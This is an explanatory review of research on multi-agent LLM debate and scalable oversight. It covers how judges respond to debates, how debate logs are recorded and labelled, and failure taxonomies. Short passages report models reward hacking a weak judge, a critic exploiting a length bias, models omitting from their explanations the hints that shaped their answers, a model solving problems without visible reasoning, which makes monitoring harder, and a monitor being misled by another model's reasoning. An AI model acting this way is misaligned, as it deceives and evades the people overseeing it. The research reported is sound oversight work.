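A vote picks the answer the agents give most often. If the right answer to a yes-or-no question comes up only 40% of the time, a vote of nine independent answers is right 27% of the time, and a larger vote is right less often. Debate is most likely to do better than voting on such questions, provided that an agent in the minority can give a reason the others can check. The objection about Peter in the knights-and-knaves puzzle is such a reason.

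Debate must also do better than one model revising its own answer, so the other agents have to contribute something that the model would not find by rechecking its work. Models of similar strength that make different errors can do this, and so can agents with different documents, as long as they share what they read. Giving copies of one model different roles is a weaker substitute. When Choi and colleagues assigned Qwen agents roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate answered 229 of 272 medical questions correctly and voting answered 224, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

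Debate can also help only if there are enough errors left to correct. In experiments by Nilayam and colleagues, debate did not improve GPT-4.1's performance on easy word problems but did on the difficult AIME contest.

Agents cannot vote on free-text biographies or summaries, so the main alternative to debate for these tasks is solo revision. Choi and colleagues tested debate on 30 news articles by measuring how much the wording of the agents' summaries overlapped with that of reference summaries, which is a poor measure of accuracy. The best single agent scored 0.276, and the best agent after three rounds of debate scored 0.283.

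## Whether a judge who reads the debate corrects its own mistakes

In the procedures compared so far, the agents that argue also give the final answer. When a separate judge decides, the debaters usually have to defend their assigned positions to the end, so they don't drift towards agreement, and only the judge can correct or introduce an error. The result then depends on whether the judge can tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

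### Measuring the judge before and after

An experimenter can ask the judge for an answer before and after it reads the debate, then count its corrections and corruptions. Agents' changes between rounds can be counted in the same way. An older method, which compares judges who read a debate with judges who answer directly, does not provide these counts.

Most experimenters also compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may question the adviser. They usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, to imitate a system whose supervisor can't detect its errors. A judge that always believed such an adviser would score 50%, so consultancy is easy for debate to beat.

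In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and with direct answering on nine sets of questions, using models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of question. It clearly beat direct answering only when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, and giving the judge the article worked even better. When everyone had the same information, judges somewhat weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate. A judge as strong as the debaters did worse after reading a debate than when it answered directly.

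### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a before-and-after experiment from October 2026 with 507 human judgments and more than 75,000 model judgments. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten topics such as supersonic aircraft and planets outside the solar system. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one claim in three turns of up to 100 words.

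The researchers added a rule to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous wording. In one pair, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false claim is that it supported research into such flights and then gave up on them as not viable. A debater could defend the false claim while admitting that supersonic airliners existed, since the US government did fund one until 1971. The rule required this debater to argue throughout that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This kept the two positions distinct, but it also made the debater with the false claim defend a more extreme version of it, which may be easier to refute.

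The table shows how the people who judged alone changed their answers. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| What people read | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% to 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| A single adviser | 51.3% to 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

Debate corrected 35% of people's errors, and the adviser corrected 41%. Debate's advantage was that people kept more of their right answers, abandoning 11% of them after a debate and 44% after listening to an adviser.

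The rise in accuracy after debate is unlikely to be chance (p = .028 after adjustment for multiple tests). But with only 92 people, the margin of error is about ten points, so the final accuracy of 57.6% is compatible with guessing. Guessing a second time would not explain the changes, because if the 23 people who switched had done so at random, nine or ten of them should have gone from right to wrong, and only four did. The experiment had no group that answered twice without reading the debate, so it can't show how much people would have improved just by thinking again.

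Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. For example, someone who had learned that supersonic airliners existed should have recognised that a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

Listening to an adviser raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although their accuracy fell slightly. After a debate, high confidence was a better sign that a judgment was right. Judgments with a confidence of 85 or more were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% of all judgments.

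Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found the same pattern among people with strong prior beliefs. In 448 debates and 448 consultancies, 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged factual claims about the disease. The debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to sources, and the judges could question them. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with an adviser.

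Based on the published figures, people with mainstream views corrected about the same share of their wrong judgments with debate (43%) as with an adviser (42%), but they changed fewer of their right judgments to wrong ones with debate (13%, compared with 36%). Sceptics improved with both procedures, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. Each person judged several claims, so the sessions provide less evidence than the same number of independent judgments would.

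The comparison also depends on how often the adviser is wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people ended up right 84% of the time when the adviser defended the right answer and 37% of the time when it defended the wrong one. If people reacted the same way to more reliable advisers, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would beat debate.

Advisers that choose their own answers can be that reliable. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, a model that chose which answer to defend was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type. Debate had no general advantage in accuracy in this setup, but judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice when a second debater opposed it.

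### Models as judges

The October 2026 experiment gave model judges the same debates. These are the results for five models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% to 90.40% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% to 95.96% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% to 91.33% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
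| GPT-4o | 86.36% to 84.85% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% to 78.95% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 is statistically significant (p = .044), though the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 is just short of it (p = .068). None of the five models is a current flagship.

Much of the contrast between people and Claude comes from their starting accuracy. Both lost 10.5% of their right answers. To avoid a net loss, the correction rate needs to be only 0.7 times the corruption rate at people's starting accuracy of 41%, but 5.8 times at Claude's 85%. Claude's accuracy would have fallen even if it had corrected errors as often as people did. It still finished 21 points above theirs.

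The instructions may also have lowered the models' scores. The prompt before the debate asks which statement is correct, but the published prompt for the final decision also tells the judge not to rely on general knowledge. If all the judges received that prompt, some may have relied on the transcript instead of their own knowledge.

To bring the models' starting accuracy closer to that of people, the researchers told half of the judges to hold the true general belief about a topic and half to hold the false one. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 52.3% to 50.8%, while GPT-4o's rose from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%. A model that stays wrong may only be following its instructions, so these results are weak evidence of how models revise their own beliefs.

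The order of the arguments strongly affected the accuracy of small open models. Llama 3.1 8B was right 74.4% of the time before the debate. Afterwards it was right 83.3% of the time if the correct side's argument came first and 42.4% if it came second. An experimenter who used only one order would have concluded either that debate improved this judge's accuracy or that it greatly reduced it.

### Panels of judges

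A panel of judges can vote on a debate or discuss it. The researchers formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and counted each group's votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The votes came from people who had taken part in the other experiments, so they don't add separate evidence that debate works.

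Discussing the debate did not clearly improve human judges' accuracy. Judges in groups of two to four were 52.0% accurate before the debate, 63.0% after it, and 62.2% after discussing it together. Their average confidence still rose by five points during the discussion. In another test, each person discussed the debate with two models, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

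Model judges who discussed their decisions tended to conform, as models do in debates without a judge. The accuracy of panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 copies with assigned beliefs fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus. In panels of seven copies that did not have to agree, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. When panels of seven drew on five different models, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised the panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different demographic profiles in their prompts, so the variety of models may not be the only reason for the difference.

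### When both debaters are wrong

In the experiments with people, one of the two debaters always defended the right answer. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published tests in which debaters chose their own answers, so both could be right or both wrong. The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles, and the judge was always weaker than the debaters. Judges were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons. The two methods tied in four, and debate did better in one. Showing the judge the proposed solutions without any arguments worked about as well or better in nearly every case.

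The clearest failure came when two GPT-5-mini debaters each wrote a program and the weaker GPT-5-nano judged both.

| What the judge saw | Wrong programs it accepted |
|---|---|
| The programs only | 30% |
| The programs and a separate defence of each | 39% |
| The programs and a debate | 90% |

When both programs were wrong, the judge's verdict was right 62% of the time with separate defences and 11% with a debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Both programs were right in 82% of rounds, so these rates come from a minority of the tasks, but those are the tasks where a supervisor most needs the judge.

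Disagreements between the debaters also often pointed to faults in the tasks. In the original set of 1,140 programming tasks, the researchers found 208 with ambiguous specifications and 171 with broken tests.

Three months later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported better results with a different arrangement, in which one model proposed a solution and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two.

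Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In one pairing without a gain, the judge worked through the solution itself in 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed after consultancy. After debate, it did so in only 31% and mostly summarised the two sides' arguments in the rest. With only five pairings, the researchers can't tell whether these two conditions or general differences in ability explain the gains. They also found that later rebuttals added nothing to the gain from the critic's first statement.

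Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it for convincing a weaker judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When they also trained the model as a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. With an even weaker judge, an extra round of rebuttal helped, which it had not done in the tests without training.

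The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards longer critiques. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, which left less room for careful explanation.

### What a judge can check without help

Whether a judge can settle a dispute depends on what kind of contradiction it is.

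| The debaters disagree about | What would settle it | Can the judge settle it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the steps of an argument fit together | The argument itself | Yes, if the judge can follow it |
| Whether a program or rule fails in a particular case | Working through that case | Yes, if the case is small enough |
| Whether something happened | A reliable source | Only if the judge already knows |
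| Whether a quotation supports a claim | The passage around the quotation | Only if the judge can read that passage |
| What a term in the question means | The person who asked | No, but the judge can notice when a debater changes the meaning |

The critics in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues helped because they could offer objections that the judge could test without trusting the critic. A critic could name an input for which a program produced the wrong output, or point to a grid that broke the proposed rule for a puzzle.

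The debater defending the true answer may be the one who makes an error the judge can check. In the published debate about supersonic flight, the debater with the true claim wrote that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, then argued that a ban in 1973 had "directly constrained a functioning market". A judge can see from the dates alone that Concorde could not have been part of such a market in 1973. The opponent's case rested on the false claim that no reliable supersonic airliner existed, but nothing in the transcript disproves it. A judge that counted only the errors it could verify would therefore have leaned towards the wrong answer.

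Letting the judge look up a few facts does not necessarily solve this problem. In a small independent experiment, an honest and a dishonest copy of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about fictional worlds. Only the debaters could read the descriptions of the worlds, but the judge could ask another model whether a description supported a particular statement. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

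| Questions allowed | Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | Judge: Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | n/a |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except those in the last row, which come from only 39. A few questions made the larger judge several times more likely to pick the wrong side. The smaller judge's results show the same pattern, but less clearly.

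Most of the larger judge's new mistakes began with a misleading answer from the fact-checking model. In one case the judge asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention a dispute, so the fact-checking model should have replied "not addressed". It replied "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and then trusted the rest of that debater's case. A judge with only a few questions needs to use them on the claims that decide the debate, and to treat a claim the text doesn't address differently from one it contradicts.

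## Recording a debate and labelling its errors

A debate log records what each agent saw, wrote and answered in each round. An experimenter needs this log to tell whether agents corrected a false claim or merely stopped making it.

### What a debate log must hold

| What to store | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Each agent's model version, settings and instructions | Agents may differ because of their settings and not because of their roles |
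| The exact prompt each agent received in each round | An agent can respond only to what it saw |
| The full reply, unedited | A program may misread the answer, and labellers need the exact wording |
| The answer the program extracted, or the reason it found none | Counts of corrections and corruptions depend on it |
| The separate claims in each reply, and how the agent defines key terms | An answer can stay the same while the claims behind it change |
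| The evidence cited, with the surrounding passage | A genuine quotation may not support the claim |
| Stated confidence in each round | Confidence can rise without any new argument |
| The reason given for each change of answer | Labellers can compare it with what the agent had just read |

Settings are easy to overlook when recording a debate. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks, mostly at a temperature of 0.7 (the temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is). But in some programming tasks, the agents that wrote code ran at about 0.7 to 0.8 and the agents that reviewed it ran at 0.3 to 0.5. If the reviewers had changed their answers less often, the lower temperature could have been the cause. The record also needs the model version, because a product name doesn't identify it. de Wynter and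 Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, held some of their debates with ChatGPT and could say only that it "purportedly" ran on GPT-4 Turbo at the time.

The log must record each prompt as the agent received it, after any shortening or shuffling. If an objection came after the 400-character cut in Shu's experiment, the other agents never saw it, but in a log of full replies they would appear to have ignored it.

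A debate log needs separate entries for different kinds of unreadable answers. On average, 46% of the debates run by Pitre, Hou and colleagues contained at least one answer recorded as "unknown". In 53% of these cases the agent had discussed the question without committing to an answer, and in 37% it had written nothing. Only 3% were clear failures to follow the required format. Noncommittal answers and empty replies need different fixes, but a log that stores only "unknown" doesn't distinguish them.

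### A labelled example

Suppose two agents must say whether a town library got busier between 2024 and 2025. Both have the library's annual report, which gives these facts:

- Visits rose from 40,000 to 44,000.
- Loans fell from 30,000 to 27,000.
- The library closed for three weeks in March 2025.

The answer key is "yes" because the librarian who wrote the question was thinking of visits. After round 0, each agent also reads its own and the other agent's last reply.

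| Round | Agent | Reply | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | "Yes. The library stayed open throughout both years, and visits rose from 40,000 to 44,000, or 4%." | Yes | 80 |
| 0 | B | "No. Loans fell from 30,000 to 27,000, and the library closed for three weeks in March 2025." | No | 75 |
| 1 | A | "Yes. The report does mention the closure, so I was wrong about that. Visits still rose by 4%, from 40,000 to 44,000." | Yes | 85 |
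| 1 | B | "No. Loans fell by 3,000, so the library was less busy." | No | 70 |
| 2 | A | "Yes. Visits rose despite the closure." | Yes | 90 |
| 2 | B | "Yes. A makes a good case, and I agree that the library got busier." | Yes | 85 |

The log contains one contradiction of each kind. A labeller marks a contradiction as corrected if an agent later withdraws or replaces the faulty claim, as surviving if it is still unresolved when the debate ends, and as disappeared if the agents stop mentioning it without resolving it.

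| Contradiction | First appearance | What happens next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual discrepancy: A says the library stayed open, B says it closed for three weeks | Round 0 | A checks the report and withdraws its claim | Corrected in round 1 |
| Logical inconsistency: A calls a rise from 40,000 to 44,000 "4%" when it is 10% | Round 0 | A repeats the figure in round 1, B never objects, and A leaves it out in round 2 | Disappears in round 2 |
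| Ambiguous definition: "busier" means more visits to A and more loans to B | Round 0 | B switches to "yes" without saying what it now means by "busier" | Survives, hidden by agreement |

A table of answers would show only that A kept a right answer and that B kept a wrong one before correcting it. The one error that an agent demonstrably fixed would not appear, because A answered "yes" both before and after the fix. B's last reply would appear as a success, although B's "no" was right for loans and B gave no reason for abandoning it.

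Each label should cite the exact words that support it and the round in which they appear. Anyone who doubts that the percentage error disappeared can then check A's three replies.

### From open reading to written categories

Labellers should first describe what went wrong in their own words, because they are more likely to notice only the listed errors if they start with a ready-made list. Pitre, Hou and colleagues had already built a taxonomy of errors with the help of language models. To test it, they asked three people to read each of 200 failed debates without seeing the taxonomy. Of the errors these readers described, 93.4% fitted one of its detailed categories. The readers then went through the debates again with the taxonomy.

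Trial labelling shows where definitions are unclear. After a test round, de Wynter and Yuan replaced the term "premises" with "reasons" and added instructions for arguments with unstated premises. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems. They agreed least about whether a system was repeating itself or had stalled, and the researchers wrote an explicit rule for that category. The library debate would benefit from a rule on whether leaving out a wrong figure counts as correcting it.

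Labellers should not know whether the group's final answer was right. Someone who knows that a debate failed will look for the mistake that caused the failure and may overlook the same mistake in a debate that succeeded. In the library example, labellers need the annual report to check the facts, but they don't need the answer key.

Category definitions can also reveal a debate's outcome. One category used by Pitre, Hou and colleagues covers disagreements that agents fail to turn into a correct final answer. This fault is therefore almost impossible in a successful debate, however badly the agents handled their disagreement. For a later test, the researchers rewrote the definition so that it depended on whether anyone had settled the disagreement on its merits.

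Failed debates need to be compared with successful ones, because an error that is common in failures may be just as common in successes. Pitre, Hou and colleagues had a model label 500 successful debates without knowing how they ended, and it found at least one error in 91.2% of them. But the failed debates were labelled using a different procedure, with a prompt that assumed something had gone wrong. Communication errors appeared more often in successes (34.6%) than in failures (18.4%). The researchers attribute this mainly to the different prompts and advise readers to trust only large gaps between the two groups. A cleaner design would mix both kinds of debate and label them all with the same prompt.

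### Measuring agreement between labellers

Two labellers can agree often by chance, especially if they both use one label most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let p(o) be the share of cases on which they agree, and p(e) the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but at their usual rates:

κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e))

If two people read 100 replies and mark those that contain a logical inconsistency, a kappa of 1 means they agree on every reply, and a kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance.

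| | Second labeller: inconsistent | Second labeller: consistent |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: inconsistent | 15 | 5 |
| First labeller: consistent | 10 | 70 |

The two labellers agree on 85 of the 100 replies, so the observed agreement, p(o), is 0.85. The first marks 20% as inconsistent and the second 25%. By chance they would both choose "inconsistent" in 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of cases and "consistent" in 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, so the expected agreement, p(e), is 0.65. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57.

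Now suppose inconsistencies are rarer. Both labellers mark one reply as inconsistent, the first marks four others, the second marks five different ones, and they agree that the remaining 90 are consistent. Agreement rises to 91%, but kappa falls to 0.13 because they rarely mark the same replies. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) describes this problem with three models as labellers. They agreed on nearly every answer for one rare label because they almost never used it, yet their average kappa across all labels was 0.118. Researchers often require a kappa of at least 0.60, and some require 0.80.

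Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more labellers, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels. When a debate can have several labels, researchers sometimes use the Jaccard index, which doesn't correct for chance agreement. The three readers employed by Pitre, Hou and colleagues reached 0.82 on this index for broad categories and 0.73 for detailed ones.

Finding the step where an error began is harder than finding which agent made it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a study of failures in multi-agent systems, measured agreement between annotators before they discussed the cases. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent responsible and 0.64 for the step at which the failure started. After discussion the annotators agreed on every case only because the procedure required it, so agreement has to be measured beforehand.

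### How far models can do the labelling

Reading thousands of replies by hand is expensive, and researchers increasingly give the work to models. de Wynter and Yuan tested this on 51 debates, most of them between a person and a model. Five professional annotators judged, among other things, whether the reasons for each argument were consistent, relevant and convincing. Their average kappa was 0.86 on the arguments but only 0.41 on who had won. (This was a weighted kappa, which treats a near miss on a scale as less serious than a large one.)

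GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 then did the same task. Their agreement with the human labels reached 81% at best, on whether the reasons were consistent, where GPT-4o had a kappa of about 0.6. On other labels, kappa fell as low as 0. People called 24% of the debates a draw, while no model did so in more than 4%. The models also often contradicted their own scores. On average, they chose the player whose arguments they had rated higher as the winner in only 55% of debates, compared with 73% for people.

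de Wynter and Yuan put the better results down to models' habit of choosing the most common label. That habit can produce high percentage agreement but not a high kappa, since a labeller that always gives the same label has a kappa of 0. GPT-4o must have recognised some of the inconsistencies that people saw. The conclusion that such models do not understand debates is also too strong, because a model can understand an argument and still apply a scoring scale differently. All four models are now old.

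Models seem to label debates better when the task is divided into steps. When Pitre, Hou and colleagues asked models to label whole debates directly, the results were unreliable, especially for detailed categories. In their main procedure, a model first summarised each failed debate with supporting evidence, then assigned categories. These labels matched the final human ones with an F1 of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones, although common categories dominate both scores. A model's labels may also be inconsistent. In a separate test, one model labelled the same debates twice for agreement reached too early, using almost identical definitions, and the two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.62.

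#### Token probabilities

A log can also hold information that isn't in the text. A model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, and a program can save the probability p of each token it chooses. The average log-probability of a reply with n tokens is

(log p(1) + log p(2) + … + log p(n)) / n

This figure is higher when the wording was more predictable to the model that wrote it. *The Confident Liar* compares such figures with reasoning quality in debates about essay marks. One GPT-4o-mini agent argued for a range of marks and another looked for weaknesses in its case. GPT-5-mini then rated each reply's reasoning and flagged severe faults such as invented evidence.

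| | Agent that argued for a mark | Agent that criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between token probabilities and rated quality | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Chance of ranking a severely faulty reply below a sound one | 80% | 63% |

Guessing would rank the two replies correctly half the time. A low-probability reply from the first agent is worth checking, but low probability is a weak sign of error for the critic, whose objections matter most in a debate. A good objection may be improbable because it raises something new.

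Both rows probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the one that worked best in each case. They planned to include mathematics and factual questions and to compare several judges, but ran only the essay task with one judge. The results also leave out the third part of the planned comparison, whether token probabilities or rated quality predict a correct final answer.

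#### Measures of the exchange

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, calculate scores from the agents' changes of position and a model's rating of their reasoning, q, from 0 to 1. For questions with fixed answers, the four main measures work roughly as follows:

- Engagement is the average of q over all opportunities to revise, counting 0 whenever an agent keeps its answer.
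- Responsiveness measures how often agents switch to an answer with more support among the others.
- Influence asymmetry is 0 if all agents win over others equally and 1 if a single agent does all the persuading.
- Balance is low if most of the disagreement vanishes in one round or if the group keeps moving together and apart.

The library debate shows what these scores can miss. The two agents have four opportunities to revise in total, two each, and B changes its answer at one of them. Suppose the rating model gives B's "A makes a good case" a q of 0.2. If B had instead written "The librarian's question is about visits, and those rose", the q might have been 0.9.

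| Measure | B gives no argument | B gives a good argument |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.05 | 0.225 |
| Influence asymmetry | 1 | 1 |
| Balance | 0 | 0 |

Only the engagement score distinguishes the two cases. In both, the other two scores indicate domination and a sudden collapse of disagreement. A larger group gets the same two scores if one agent presents a valid proof and everyone else accepts it at once. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues recognise that unequal influence can be desirable when one agent knows the answer, and they designed the measures mainly for discussions in which each agent has something different to contribute. Responsiveness has a related weakness, because an agent that follows the majority scores well if the rating model rates its explanation highly.

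The measures do detect extreme behaviour. When the researchers told one agent to dominate, the score for evenly shared influence fell by 83%, far more than the other three scores did. The researchers also showed people pairs of debates about politics or city planning. The four measures combined matched people's preference 70% to 75% of the time, compared with 56% to 63% for a model's overall rating. But the researchers had asked people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which are nearly the same qualities the scores measure.

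On 100 exam questions, the combined score correlated with a correct final answer at 0.52 to 0.57. When the first majority was wrong, high-scoring debates reached the correct answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for low-scoring ones. Part of this gap arises because a group that starts out wrong can rarely recover unless agents change their answers, and changing answers raises engagement. The rating model may also have given higher marks to reasoning that led to an answer it could identify as correct.

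### Stated reasons and real causes

In the log, B writes that it switched because A made a good case. But Batra and colleagues found that agents in a debate have often settled on a new answer before they write their reasons. This did not happen when neutral filler replaced the other agents' messages, so the messages themselves mattered, whatever reasons the agents gave afterwards.

Models' explanations also leave out influences that an experimenter knows about. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes tests in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. But an omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. The article also cites Zaman and Srivastava, who showed that a hint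 can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them.

Some reasoning never appears in the log. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes tests of GPT-6 Astra for the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model reportedly wrote down no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes.

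A plausible explanation can also mislead the labeller. Exame reports a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of rule-breaking by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the other model's actions, and 51% when it also read the reasoning. The number of records is unknown, and in other tests reading the reasoning helped. Labellers could guard against this by marking what changed between rounds before reading the agent's explanation.

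An experimenter can test B's stated reason with the kind of comparison that Hao and colleagues used, generating B's last reply many times with only A's argument removed from the prompt and many times with A's whole reply removed. This requires the log to contain the full prompt that B received.

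## What debate logs show about strengths and weaknesses

Researchers need many debate logs to find out which faults matter, because a single log can show only how one debate went wrong. Pitre and colleagues ran 7,300 tasks in which teams of open models answered questions about finance, medicine, ethics and general knowledge, or wrote programs. For most questions, the agents answered alone in round 0, then read one another's answers for up to four more rounds, stopping once they agreed. If they never agreed, a moderator model picked the answer. The final answer was wrong in 3,543 tasks, and 3,211 of those debates had gone beyond round 0.

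Pitre and colleagues built their list of faults from these 3,211 failed debates. For each debate, a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, proposed three to eight short tags for what went wrong. The researchers merged near-duplicates and had the model sort the remaining tags into six broad categories chosen in advance. A program then clustered the tags that fit none of these categories, and another model decided whether each cluster needed a new label. The finished list has 26 narrower labels.

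How often a label appears depends on which other labels are available. Of the 3,211 debates, only one has the label "sycophancy", but 1,053 have a label for agents that agree because others agree. The "sycophancy" count alone would therefore understate how often agents defer to one another.

### Faults in successful and failed debates

In 94.9% of the failed debates, the agents failed to recover from an error or correct it. A high rate is expected almost by definition, because these debates ended with a wrong answer, so it is more informative to compare them with the 500 successful debates, which also went beyond round 0. The table shows the share of debates in each group with at least one fault of each kind. The last two rows are narrower labels within the recovery and consensus categories.

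| Fault | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery or correction | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus or decision | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates. The largest relative difference was in persistent wrong framing, where agents keep a mistaken interpretation after being offered a correction or an alternative. Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful debates differ from failed ones in whether agents recover from mistakes, not in whether they make them.

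This conclusion is weaker because the two groups were labelled with different prompts. The prompt for failed debates listed communication, coordination, tool use and recovery as areas to focus on, but not reasoning. A follow-up prompt for the same debates included "premature consensus" and "failed recovery" as possible tags. The figures for failed debates therefore probably undercount reasoning errors and overcount the faults listed in the prompts. Human labels closely matched the automatic ones, but the human readers also read failed debates and described what had gone wrong.

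Premature consensus no longer appeared to be a sign of failure when the same study compared right and wrong debates more fairly, using the same questions and labelling for both. For each of 152 questions, Pitre and colleagues took one debate that had ended right and one that had ended wrong. A model labelled all 304 debates without knowing the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134 of them, split almost evenly between right and wrong debates, though the definition was slightly stricter than in the main study.

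Pitre and colleagues did not repeat this test for persistent wrong framing, a label that has a different weakness. Agents that keep a mistaken interpretation to the end will rarely give the right answer, so the large difference between 8% and 60% is partly circular.

The study also gives two figures for consensus faults in failed debates, 83.4% in the text and 93% in the table. The 83.4% figure covers all 3,211 failed debates. The table leaves out the 934 programming debates and weights the rest to match the mix of questions in the successful group. If the weighting made little difference, only about 60% of the failed programming debates had a consensus fault, and about 63% had a reasoning error. So the finding that reasoning errors are equally common in successful and failed debates doesn't extend to programming.

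### How often debate changed the majority's answer

A list of faults drawn from failed debates leaves out the debates that corrected an error. Pitre and colleagues also report how often the first majority answer and the final answer were right, and the figures below are derived from those results. HotpotQA and MuSiQue contain questions that require several linked facts, FinQA covers company accounts, and MedQA covers medicine.

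| Questions | First majority right | Final answer right | Wrong majorities corrected | Right majorities lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 41.3% | 61.3% | 42% | 12% |
| MuSiQue | 21.1% | 35.6% | 21% | 8% |
| FinQA | 36.8% | 47.7% | 20% | 5% |
| MMLU | 54.3% | 66.0% | 29% | 3% |
| MedQA | 7.2% | 63.0% | 61% | 5% |
| Ethics | 70.5% | 61.5% | 11% | 17% |

Most wrong majorities stayed wrong on every set except MedQA, but accuracy still rose on five of the six sets. The MedQA gain is misleading, because random guessing would score well above 7.2% on multiple-choice questions. Agents often discussed these questions without committing to an answer, so much of the gain probably came from agents that later gave one. Missing answers and ties in round 0 may have inflated the other gains too. Pitre and colleagues did not test how much the agents would have improved if each had revised its answers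 alone.

Accuracy fell only on the ethics questions, where the initial majority answer was right most often. Because 70.5% of those initial answers were right, debate had to correct wrong answers at 2.4 times the rate at which it corrupted right ones to avoid a loss. The actual ratio was only 0.6.

Increasing the team from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures. The share of debates in which a correct minority was overruled rose from 11.4% to 17.7%, and the share in which it prevailed fell from 7.9% to 2.5%. A larger team is more likely to include an agent with the right answer, which could explain why correct minorities were overruled more often but not why they prevailed less often.

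### The order in which faults appear

In the failed debates, reasoning errors and misreadings were most common in round 0. The number of faults peaked in round 1, when agents first read one another's answers and consensus faults became more common. In later rounds, failures to recover made up a growing share of the faults. Some of this order is inevitable, because agents can converge only after seeing one another's answers and can fail to recover only after someone has made an error.

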